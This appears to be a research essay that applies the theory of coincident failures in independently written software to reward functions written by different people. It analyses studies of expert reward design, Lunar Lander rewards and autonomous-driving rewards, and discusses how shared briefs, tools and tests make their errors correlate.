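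Even a distribution that does not depend on the products can change the result a great deal. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) studies what happens when the frequencies of the cases change but θ stays the same. In the five-case example, suppose that case 4 came up every time. Each program would fail with probability 0.7 and both with probability 0.49, over 130 times the original joint rate. Yet the failures would be independent, because a single case has no variation in difficulty. If an agent keeps returning to one badly specified situation, the errors of two rewards could therefore be statistically independent while the second reward gives very little protection.

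The difficulty function also does not record the direction of an error. A reward that overrates a behaviour leads the agent towards it, and one that underrates it leads the agent away. Both count as failures if they misrank the same pair, although averaging the two rewards might cancel the errors.

Littlewood and colleagues discuss a similar problem with control systems, whose inputs also depend on what came before. They recommend treating a whole mission, such as one flight, as a single case. For rewards, the equivalent case is a whole environment layout, and a reward fails on a layout if the best policy under that reward falls short there. The agent's choices then take place within the case, and the designer or the deployment environment determines how often each layout occurs. Layouts therefore fit the model better than states or pairs of behaviours do.

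When two programs both fail, there is no correct answer to pass on. But an agent trained on a combination of two rewards follows neither of them exactly, so the fact that both are invalid in some layout does not mean the combination is invalid there too.

### When writers use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this restriction to study forced diversity, which means deliberately giving the teams different methods. Writers who use method A have a difficulty function θ_A, and those who use method B have another, θ_B. On a fixed case the two failures are still independent, with a joint probability of θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over cases now gives

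P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative if cases hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the methods have identical difficulty functions, the covariance equals the variance in the earlier formula.

Suppose two cases are equally common. Products of method A fail on the first with probability 0.3 and on the second with probability 0.1, while products of method B fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. Both methods have an average failure rate of 0.2, so two products would fail together at a rate of 0.04 if their failures were independent. Two products of method A fail together with probability (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. One product of each method fails together with probability (0.03 + 0.03)/2 = 0.03, which is lower than the rate under independence.

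Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so θ_Aθ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². But if one method is much less reliable, a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two products of the better method. If method B in the example had failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the covariance would still be negative, but the mixed pair would fail together with probability 0.06, compared with 0.05 for two products of method A.

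It is doubtful that real difficulty functions ever have a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation for two groups of programs in Knight and Leveson's data. The correlation was negative in data from another experiment, in which researchers planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Detecting the negative correlation also took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any real project would have.

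Different language models can also count as different methods in this sense. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model failed more similarly than programs from different models, and that edge cases widened this gap, especially for GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini. Hard inputs apparently expose weaknesses specific to each model. But joint failures were also more common on edge cases, so the models did not have opposite difficulties.

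### Why more diversity can hurt a vote of three

The results so far concern pairs that fail only if both members fail. A nuclear reactor's two safety programs form such a pair if either one can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Miller found that diversity helps these systems, and larger ones that need only one working member, when the methods are equally good. For instance, if five programs are developed using three methods, splitting them two, two and one among the methods is better than splitting them three, one and one.

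This does not carry over to a two-out-of-three vote, which fails if just two members do. For example, three hard cases might each occur with a frequency of 0.001 among many easy ones. If products of method A always fail on the first and second hard cases, those of method B on the second and third, and those of method C on the first and third, every product has a failure rate of 0.002.

If all three voters use method A, they all fail on the same two hard cases, so the vote also has a failure rate of 0.002. If each voter uses a different method, any two of them share only one hard case, which halves a pair's joint failure rate from 0.002 to 0.001. But two of the three voters now fail on every hard case, so the vote's failure rate rises to 0.003. Two failures are enough to make the majority wrong, so when all three voters failed together, the third failure didn't affect the result. Spreading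 the failures out gave one more case a wrong majority.

The example is extreme, and mixing methods will often help a vote too. But according to Littlewood and Miller, every simple rule for choosing the best mix in a two-out-of-three system seems to rely on conditions nobody can verify in practice. This matters for rewards because one proposed way to combine them is to take the median. With three writers, the median is wrong whenever two of the rewards are too high or two are too low.

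### Averages and particular pairs

Both models describe the average over all the pairs a population of writers could produce, but a designer has only one pair, which may behave very differently. In the five-case example, 42% of pairs consist of P4 and one of the other programs, and these never fail together. In another 36%, each program is either P2 or P3, both of which fail on cases 3 and 4. These pairs fail together with probability 0.0085, more than twice the average for pairs and more than the average for a single program.

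Real programs vary in the same way. Many pairs of the coding agents' programs failed on exactly the same inputs. But among the 210 pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, Ron and colleagues found 56 whose failures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Someone who tested only one of those 56 pairs might conclude that separate development had worked. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point by noting that two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased.

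A positive variance means that the average pair fails together more often than it would if failures were independent, but a particular pair may do better. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between specific products and cannot infer it from the development process.

### Attempts to measure the difficulty function

Measuring θ(x) requires many separately written products for the same task, but real projects have two or three. With three writers, the observed fraction that fails on a case can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Even if every case were equally difficult, these fractions would vary from case to case and make the difficulty appear to vary.

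Programming contests offer much larger samples. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used an archive of more than 2.5 million programs that people around the world had submitted to a contest website, the Online Judge, for over 1,500 problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) had 36,123 programs for one specification alone with which to explore difficulty functions. Van der Meulen lists the small size of the programs and the lack of experimental control among the archive's drawbacks.

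In these results, unreliable programs failed almost independently, but reliable ones did not. Adding a second reliable program still reduced the rate of undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. If two programs each failed on one input in 100,000, and failed independently, adding the second would reduce the rate by a factor of 100,000.

Bishop and Strigini report the difficulty function for about 3,000 first submissions to a simple problem with two numerical inputs. No input was safe, and none was disastrous: θ ranged from 0.10 to 0.23. They also derive an upper limit on the joint failure rate that requires only k, the ratio of the highest difficulty to the lowest:

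P(both fail) ≤ E[θ]² × (k + 1)²/(4k).

For these programs k is 2.25, so two of them fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts. This limit holds however often each input comes up, as long as the choice of inputs does not depend on the two programs. It becomes useless if some inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, because k is then infinite. If only the highest difficulty is known, the joint failure rate is at most that difficulty multiplied by the failure rate of a single program. In the five-case example, this cruder limit is 0.7 × 0.0058 = 0.0041, not far above the true rate of 0.0037.

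The difficulty function θ seems to have varied much more across inputs for the coding agents' programs. Ron and colleagues did not estimate it, but if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, as the published counts suggest, θ would be about 0.38 on those inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else.

For new projects, Bishop and Strigini tentatively suggest estimating difficulty from the amount of program logic each case requires. In a survey of 96 industrial control programs, they found that the number of faults grew roughly in proportion to program size. They stress that no credible method yet exists for predicting the difficulty function of a specific system. The amount of logic is even less informative for a reward function of four numbers, since every case uses the same few terms.

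Reward functions may be more like contest programs that fail often than like the carefully screened programs of 1986. If so, the ratio of actual joint failures to those expected under independence will be modest however the writers work. Two products can't fail together more often than one of them fails on average, so the ratio is at most 1/E[θ]. If rewards fail on a third of cases, two of them would both fail on one case in nine even if their failures were independent, and can fail together at most three times as often as that.

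## What do reward functions written by different people for one task show?

The study by Booth and colleagues that supplied the Hungry Thirsty examples is the closest existing evidence on whether people who write rewards separately fail together. They were studying how people design rewards, so they did not test for joint failure, but their published counts allow a rough estimate of it.

### Thirty experts and one task

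The 30 experts came from four US research universities and included 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings, and had to train at least three agents in that time. They thought aloud as they worked. Each earned $40, plus another $10 if their agent placed among the ten best. The first 12 experts struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 grid.

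Booth and colleagues checked submitted rewards with value iteration, which computes a policy from the rules of the environment instead of learning by trial and error. They ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes and compared its number of steps without hunger with that of the best policy for the task metric. This check removes the influence of the learning algorithm, but the result still depends on the discount factor the expert picked.

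| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

More than half of the experts failed the brief, which asked for a reward that would work in every placement. Submitting the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], would have been enough, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the experts shaped the reward, adding hints about how to do the task. All but two tried more than one reward function, and the average was 4.1. Practitioners seem to work this way normally. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

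### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

An expert who adjusts a reward by trial and error until one agent does well may also end up with a reward that suits only that agent's algorithm and settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting and measured how easily it can happen by training agents on thousands of reward functions.

They trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 left almost no relation between the two rankings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11. In an extreme case, agents trained on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 6 steps without hunger per episode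 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8.

A second experiment compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that the experts tried during their sessions, all of which were valid in the easy placements. The rankings from PPO and A2C had the highest correlation, at 0.25. Four of the other five pairs of algorithms had correlations slightly below zero.

Experts overfitted too, by a fairly broad definition. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy placements. They retrained agents on all of these experts' rewards, using three algorithms at standard settings. They counted an expert as having overfitted if, under any of the three algorithms, a discarded reward led to at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes than the submitted one, or four more per episode. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had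 overfitted by this measure. For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged about 28 steps per episode with the DDQN algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 0.2. The 68% may overstate the problem, because a worse result under any one algorithm was enough, even if the expert had never used that algorithm.

If people tune their reward functions to different learning algorithms, overfitting could make their errors less alike. But an agent that learns from all of these reward functions uses only one algorithm, and those tuned to other algorithms may all work badly with it.

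### A habit that most experts shared

Booth and colleagues also analysed what the experts said while they worked. Most of them (83%) judged how good each state was and assigned numbers accordingly, with the highest for being neither hungry nor thirsty, the lowest for being both, and numbers in between for the other two states. However, a learning agent maximises the total reward over 200 steps, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in each state. Only 30% of the experts mentioned rewards adding up. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid rewards.

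The habit helps explain why the failures cluster in the opposite corners. Many people who rank the states this way decide that thirst is worse than hunger, so they give a fairly high reward to being hungry but not thirsty. Like the water-bonus reward, this does no harm when the food is close but keeps the agent at the water when the food is far.

The thirst-penalty reward came from an expert labelled P25, who reasoned in this way. The water-bonus reward came from P23, one of the few who thought about accumulation. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of searching for food. P23 submitted such a reward anyway, perhaps because the insight came too late, and ended up with the same useless policy as P25.

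Experts who shared a habit did not all make the same error. If 25 experts weighed the states and 16 submitted rewards that failed in the opposite corners, at least nine of the 25 wrote rewards that worked there. Some also caught their mistakes. P5 noticed that a heavy penalty for being both hungry and thirsty would punish the agent on its way back to the water, which is what went wrong in P25's reward.

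These findings are further evidence against the Manifund proposal's reading of the study. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley don't say which result makes them think strongly correlated errors very unlikely. The study does report that rankings of the same rewards under different algorithms or settings are largely uncorrelated. That shows that a reward's performance depends on how the agent learns, but not whether two people's rewards fail in the same placements.

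### A rough estimate of joint failure

The variance formula from the theory of separately written programs gives an idea of how much dependence the counts imply. The calculation is only an illustration, and Booth and colleagues did not make it themselves. The difficulty θ is the share of experts whose reward fails, which is 5/30 for adjacent corners and 16/30 for opposite corners. If both cases are equally common, the average failure rate is 0.35, and

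P(both fail) = [(5/30)² + (16/30)²]/2 ≈ 0.156.

If failures were independent, two experts' rewards would both fail with probability 0.35², or about 0.123. The joint failure rate is about 27% higher than that. When one expert's reward fails, the chance that another's also fails rises from 35% to about 45%.

The two grid sizes are different tasks, so pooling them could distort the result. Separate calculations show an excess for each:

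| Grid | Average failure rate | Joint failure rate from the formula | Joint failure rate if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.417 | 0.236 | 0.174 | 1.36 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.306 | 0.113 | 0.093 | 1.21 |
| Pooled | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.123 | 1.27 |

Weighting the two cases equally is also a choice. Eight of the 12 placements put food and water in adjacent corners, and four put them in opposite corners. Weighting the cases 2 to 1 gives a joint failure rate of 0.113 against 0.083, an excess of 36%. But this weighting treats all adjacent placements as equally easy, although walls make some routes longer.

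The formula in effect lets an expert be paired with themselves. Among pairs of different experts, the joint rate is 0.149, 22% above 0.123. Thirty experts are a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in difficulty between the placements. The published counts do not include how many experts failed in both. If none did, 5 failed only in adjacent corners and 16 only in opposite ones, and a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If all 5 who failed in adjacent corners also failed in opposite ones, the p-value is about 0.001.

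A ratio of 1.27 is much smaller than the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found among programs, but with an average failure rate of 0.35, the joint failure rate could be at most 2.9 times the rate expected if failures were independent.

The counts also do not show whether the errors in two invalid rewards would cancel if the rewards were combined. The errors of P23 and P25 do not cancel. In the earlier example with food and water nine steps apart, averaging their rewards gives a higher total for staying at the water (80) than for shuttling (33).

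Booth and colleagues published their data, so a proper test would need no new experiment. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), the only known reuse of the data, used all 31 reward functions in the public data set to develop the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. This score is based on Kendall's tau and compares a reward function's ranking of recorded behaviours with a person's.

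Their results still suggest that some reward functions shared a fault. They trained agents on 17 reward functions, some taken from the experts and some rescaled versions of the experts' rewards. Five of these give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents trained on those five averaged between 1 and 2 steps without hunger per episode, while agents trained on the other 12 averaged between 30 and 52. One pair of functions almost isolates the fault. Under [−5, 0, 3.25, 5], agents averaged 32 steps without hunger, but changing the second number, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, from 0 to 1.5 reduced this to about 1.

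This is evidence that several faulty rewards err in the same direction, but it has two limitations. Muslimani and colleagues picked the 17 functions to make contrasting pairs, so the share of faulty ones can't be used to estimate how common the fault is. They also trained their agents with three related algorithms, whereas DDQN agents in the Booth study learned well from a reward with a small positive number in the same place.

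Reading a reward function was also difficult. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of these functions and asked which one would better satisfy an expert whose preferences they had seen. With only the numbers, the practitioners picked the function that produced the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. With the alignment score, they picked correctly 93% of the time. A colleague who reviews a reward function by eye may therefore miss the same faults as its writer.

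### Later comparisons of several writers

The two later comparisons each share an author with the Booth study. In the first, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to write a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft must land between two flags.

All participants chose a weight for each of the same eight features, such as the distance to the landing pad and the use of the engines. A negative weight on distance rewards the lander for getting closer. Everyone saw the same 15 pairs of video clips and which clip in each pair a domain expert preferred. Six participants also received the alignment score after every change, and five did not. On average, participants with the score adjusted their weights 44 times and those without it 50 times.

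Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad in 125 attempts. Five of the 11 rewards never produced a successful landing. Four of these came from the five participants without the score. The table lists the five failed rewards and one successful reward for comparison, but omits the weights for speed and leg contact.

| Writer | Distance | Tilt | Side engine | Main engine | Crash | Safe landing | Success rate |
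|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| B | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −2 | 100 | 0% |
| C | −55.5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| E | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0% |
| F | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 100% |

Several faults appear more than once. D and E both reward the lander for moving away from the pad, although D worked without the alignment score and E with it. C and D both reward firing the engines, and C also rewards crashing. The signs in A's and B's rewards all look reasonable, but both penalize engine use heavily compared with how much they reward approaching the pad. F's reward is nearly the same as A's but has no engine penalties and a smaller penalty for tilting, and it succeeded every time. This suggests that A's fault lies in the size of the penalties, though the study did not test the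 differences one by one.

The study can't show whether the failures are independent. It used only one landing task, so there are no easy and hard cases to compare, and the joint failure rate on a single case mostly reflects how many writers failed. All the agents also used the same learning algorithm, so some of the zeros could be due to the agent failing to learn. The results do show that writers given the same brief and the same features can make the same basic mistakes, as well as some that only one of them makes.

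Non-experts may make different mistakes. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, recruited 15 people through the online platform Prolific. Each wrote specifications for three simple tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They watched a video of the desired behaviour and filled in a grid that gave points to each combination of a fact and an action. They also described the same behaviour as a goal by listing the facts that should be true at the end.

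Of the 45 reward functions, 24 (53%) did not reproduce the behaviour in the video. The error rate was 33% in two follow-up experiments with altered instructions. Writers more often included too much than too little. Of the original 45 rewards, 16 were correct but had more entries than necessary, and four were correct but left room for other behaviour.

Participants often made the same mistake in their goals by including a condition that was true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase, even though the robot had put it down by the end. No plan can satisfy such a goal, and 82% of the goals in the main experiment were wrong. The same habit did less harm in the rewards, because a reward function can give points for an intermediate step and still lead to the right result. The format of a specification can therefore determine whether a shared habit causes shared failures.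 Rani and colleagues do not break down the reward errors by task or by participant, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the same people failed on the same tasks.

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

All of these experiments gave people a small task and little time. Published research allows a less controlled comparison between separate groups that took as long as they needed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive simulated or real vehicles. They studied ten in detail, often with help from the original researchers, and applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

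| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain unsafe hints about how to drive? | 13 of 19 papers added hints, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a safety guarantee |
| Does it rank behaviours as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | 9 of 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
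| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases; in one paper, the car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
| Are important outcomes missing? | No count |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Did trial and error shape it? | Yes, for all 8 groups that described their process |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of 10 papers |

The second check compares two trips. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the trip where it stays parked. But the reward by Jianyu Chen and colleagues subtracts 10 points for a crash, and the car gains that many in about a fifth of a second of driving at 5 metres per second. A parked car slowly loses points. The trip that ends in a crash therefore gets a much higher total.

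The third check is how many successful trips would make up for one crash. David Isele and colleagues wrote one of the two rewards that passed the second check. It gives 1 point for crossing an intersection and takes away 10 for a crash and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that waits out the 20-second limit therefore loses 1 point. If we ignore the small time penalty while driving, a car that succeeds with probability p scores p − 10(1 − p) on average. Driving scores better than waiting when p exceeds 9/11, which means more than 4.5 crossings for each crash. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving would score better than waiting at up to about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

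Majority voting can do little to correct failures this common. With a majority vote among three of the nine rewards, 77 of the 84 possible trios would rank crashing above staying parked, and all 84 would fail the risk check.

These papers address different tasks, with some concerning intersections and others crowds of pedestrians, motorways or a race track. The groups also knew each other's published work, so the shared flaws could come from copying. Knox and colleagues do not try to determine whether they did, but their descriptions of the ten rewards contain evidence on both sides.

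Some borrowing seems likely. Five of the ten papers used the driving simulator CARLA, and one of the five introduced it, along with a reward function. Three of the five set their time limits by the same rule, the time needed to drive the route at 10 kilometres per hour. All five CARLA rewards rank the crash above staying parked, compared with two of the other four rewards that Knox and colleagues could evaluate. One of those two papers, on the racing game, shares an author with a CARLA paper, and both papers' rewards penalise distance from the centre of the lane. But nine rewards are too few to establish that the simulator made a difference.

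The penalty for a serious crash is 1, 10, 50 and 100 points in four of the CARLA papers and at most 0.00002 in the fifth, so the groups did not simply copy each other's numbers. The rewards also fail in different ways. Chen's reward gives so many points for speed that a crash hardly matters, while another subtracts the same 50 points for running out of time as for crashing, so a car can't avoid the penalty by parking. The hints differ too. One group rewarded overtaking, another penalised changing lanes, and a third rewarded steering straight ahead. Two papers by other groups also penalise distance from the centre of the lane, so several people may have come up with even that idea separately.

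The way the groups worked may also explain why their crash penalties were too low. A new agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may learn that the safest choice is not to move. A researcher who adjusts the reward until the car drives will tend to settle on a penalty that is too low for a real road. Every group that described its process used trial and error, so these groups would have been under this pressure even if they had been kept apart and could not borrow from each other.

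Later work has not separated the two explanations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight manual checks, and called it impractical to verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain this complex. A direct test would need several groups to write rewards for the same roads and car without seeing earlier reward functions.

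## What makes separate writers err together, and can it be prevented?

The groups that wrote driving rewards may have copied flaws from each other, or reached the same flaws by tuning their rewards in the same way. Keeping writers apart prevents only the copying. Writers who never communicate still share the task, a brief, training, software, tests and assumptions about what a reward is. Each of these can make their rewards fail together, and each needs its own remedy.

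### The brief

Every writer works from the same brief, so they all lack any information it leaves out. Suppose a brief calls for a robot that delivers parcels quickly but omits that the parcels are fragile. Writers who take it literally will all reward speed alone, and no combination of their rewards will protect the parcels. Ambiguity, by contrast, can lead writers to make different errors. One might take "quickly" to mean a short average delivery time, while another might take it to mean few late deliveries.

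Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes the KFK experiment, in which three teams wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. Of the 104 faults, 12 came from the specification, and 10 of those 12 survived acceptance testing, compared with 8 of the other 92. One likely reason is that people who write tests from a faulty specification build its faults into the tests.

*PODS* (1986), the report of the Project on Diverse Software, describes a similar reactor task with careful separate development by three teams in England, Norway and Finland. According to Bishop, omissions and ambiguities in the requirements caused every fault that remained when the teams tested the finished programs against each other. Yet five of the seven faults each appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the same text differently. A majority vote could correct those five,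 but not the other two if the programs that shared them failed together.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports on 20 programs with 61 distinct faults. Seven of these were similar faults in several programs. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to find by testing, but the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification. Bishop traces one of the two common faults in the six-language UCLA programs to illegible text in the specification and the other to a failure to act on a specification change.

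| Experiment | Programs | Faults shared by several programs | Role of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFK | 3 | 10 | Caused 12 of 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing |
| PODS | 3 | 2 of 7 | Caused all 7 |
| UCLA, six languages | 6 | 2 of 93 | Involved in both shared faults |
| Twenty-program experiment | 20 | 7 of 61 | Caused both of the difficult shared faults |

The obvious way to prevent shared errors is to fix the brief before anyone writes a reward, and writers' questions are a good way to find its gaps. But the answers can make the writers think alike. In the NASA experiment with four universities, each team asked 150 questions on average, and the coordinators sent every question and answer to all the teams. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, warn that this can spread one programmer's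 view of the problem to the rest. They recommend sending out only the correction, without the reasoning behind the question. For example, if a reward writer asks whether to give points for drinking, the organiser could tell everyone that only time without hunger counts, without mentioning points for drinking.

Boeing said it decided against separately written software for the 777 mainly because of this kind of communication. In an earlier project, its three teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence lost. Littlewood and Strigini think Boeing may have drawn the wrong conclusion. The questions presumably improved all three programs, and three better programs with somewhat more similar errors could have made a more reliable system.

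### Several specifications for one task

An organiser could also give writers different briefs. John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis tried this with software in 1983. They had 18 programs written from three specifications, one in English, one in the formal language OBJ and one in a notation for program designs. Knight and Leveson quote an average failure rate of 27% for single programs and 20% for sets of three.

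This small improvement does not show that the programs shared most of their failures, because they were too unreliable for voting to help much. Even if three programs each failed independently on 27% of cases, a majority vote would still fail on 3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³, or about 18%. The averages also do not show whether programs from different specifications failed together less often than programs from the same one. One person reportedly wrote all three specifications, so a single misunderstanding could have entered them all.

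PODS used two specifications, but its three programs had to meet one common requirement, which was the source of the remaining faults. Kelly and Murphy (1990), in *Achieving dependability throughout the development process*, used three formal specifications to produce several versions of distributed communications software. Littlewood and Strigini describe a related experiment from 1992 in which programs written from the same formal specification tended to share details that the other programs lacked, though the investigators could not find a direct cause. This suggests that the form of a brief influences what people write, but not that different briefs reduce joint failures. Littlewood and Strigini found no clear reason to expect different specification languages to improve reliability much beyond what separate development achieves.

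A drawback of giving writers different briefs is that the briefs may set different goals. If one writer is told to keep the average delivery time short and another to keep late deliveries few, a disagreement between their rewards no longer indicates that someone made a mistake. The organiser can reduce this risk by deriving both briefs from one short statement of the task and checking that they lead to the same ranking of a set of example runs. But all the writers then depend on that statement, and if it omits that the parcels are fragile, rewording it for each brief will not correct the omission.

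### Shared ideas and shared training

Writers can also share a misunderstanding of what a reward does. Many experts judged states one by one, without adding up rewards over time, and so set too high a reward for being hungry but not thirsty. One possible remedy is to have some writers assign points to states and others rank complete runs. Littlewood and Strigini expect the most benefit from notations that make people see a problem differently, such as one that describes the required result and another that lists the steps.

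But a new format does not always change how people think. In one software experiment, programmers who had to use the logic language Prolog imitated an ordinary step-by-step language in it. Littlewood and Strigini think this probably made the program less reliable without making it usefully different. Someone who has to rank complete runs could similarly fall back on judging how good the final state looks. Nobody appears to have tested whether switching formats makes reward writers' errors less alike.

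Common schooling and reference books also lead separate writers to make the same errors. If a textbook example rewards a car for staying in the centre of its lane, readers may include that term even on roads where the car has to move over for cyclists. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) point out that such shared blind spots remain even when developers work in complete isolation.

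An organiser can remove sample rewards from the brief and recruit writers from different professions. A driving instructor may think of situations with cyclists that a machine-learning researcher overlooks. Littlewood and Strigini suggest assigning people to the kinds of cases they know best, but do not recommend choosing them for different personalities or problem-solving styles. In a 1995 experiment, choosing people for such differences showed no benefit, whereas using different techniques did help. Writers from outside machine learning may also make more mistakes, as the high error rate among online participants suggests.

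### Shared tools and tests

A writer can reward only what the simulator records. None of the eight features in the Lunar Lander study measured time, for example, so nobody could directly penalise a slow landing. Writers who tune their rewards to the same learning algorithm may also adapt to its quirks. Giving each writer a different simulator, set of features or algorithm would remove these shared sources of error.

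Debugging can make the remaining errors more alike. A writer typically trains an agent, corrects whatever looks wrong and stops when the behaviour looks right. If everyone tests with food and water close together, nobody will notice that a bonus at the water keeps the agent there when the food is far away. In the UCLA experiment, identical faults were a larger share of the faults found after acceptance than of those removed before it, though the numbers are too small to establish a trend. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as the programmers.

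A faulty test can even cause separate programs to share a fault. In a follow-up to PODS, researchers compared new versions of the programs with the original final versions, which they had considered perfect. The comparison revealed a fault that the original programs shared, and Bishop attributes it to an incorrect acceptance test.

Comparing separately written products is an efficient way to find mistakes, and in the PODS follow-up it detected 31 of 33 faults. But comparison only reveals differences, and Littlewood and Strigini note that it mostly removes faults that would not have caused joint failures anyway. Reward writers who discuss and fix every disagreement would probably write better rewards, but their remaining errors would be more alike.

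Separate tests can help, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a randomly chosen test has an even chance of including a layout with food and water far apart. A writer's reward fails in that layout with probability 0.1 if the test included it and 0.5 if it did not. The average is 0.3, but the probability that two writers' rewards both fail depends on how they test:

| Testing arrangement | Probability that both rewards fail in the far layout |
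|---|---|
| No test | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Same randomly chosen test for both | (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13 |
| Separately chosen tests | 0.3² = 0.09 |

Salako and Strigini prove that if two developers work in the same way, drawing a random influence independently for each from the same distribution, instead of once for both, never increases their expected rate of joint failure. A shared influence adds a variance term to this rate, just as differences in difficulty between cases do, and independent draws remove the term due to sharing. The result also holds for developers who work in different ways if the influence tends to help or hurt both together, as a change in the deadline would.

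This holds only if nothing else changes. Dropping a shared test without replacing it makes the errors depend less on that test, but in the example it nearly doubles the rate of joint failure.

### Parts of the task that are hard for everyone

Some cases, such as the far corners of Hungry Thirsty, remain hard whatever brief, tools and tests the writers have. In the NASA experiment, two programs had different faults in the part that detected broken sensors. Bishop explains that both were likely to fail when a sensor's status changed, so they failed together in bursts.

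Bishop also describes error masking, in which part of a calculation hides an error most of the time. For example, suppose two rewards score how well a car parks, but only if it reaches its destination, which happens in 5% of recorded runs. In those runs, one writer's parking score is wrong 20% of the time and the other's 10% of the time, independently. Over all runs, the rewards fail 1% and 0.5% of the time, so if these failures were independent, both rewards would fail together in 0.005% of runs. They actually fail together in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of runs, which is 20 times as often.

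The factor of 20 is 1 divided by 0.05, the share of runs in which the parking score counts, because the writers' error rates cancel out. Bishop and his colleagues found this pattern in the PODS programs, where some different pairs of faults had puzzlingly similar levels of dependence. Knight and Leveson's missile problem contains many conditions that can hide errors in this way, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

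Masking makes the second reward look less useful than it is. When the first parking score is wrong, the second is wrong only 10% of the time. A designer should therefore measure how much protection the second reward gives by testing the parking scores on runs in which the car arrives.

The PODS programs also contained faults that never caused joint failures. In some pairs, one program's error always turned a correct 0 into a 1, while the other's always turned a correct 1 into a 0. The same could happen with rewards if one writer always overrates drinking and another always underrates it.

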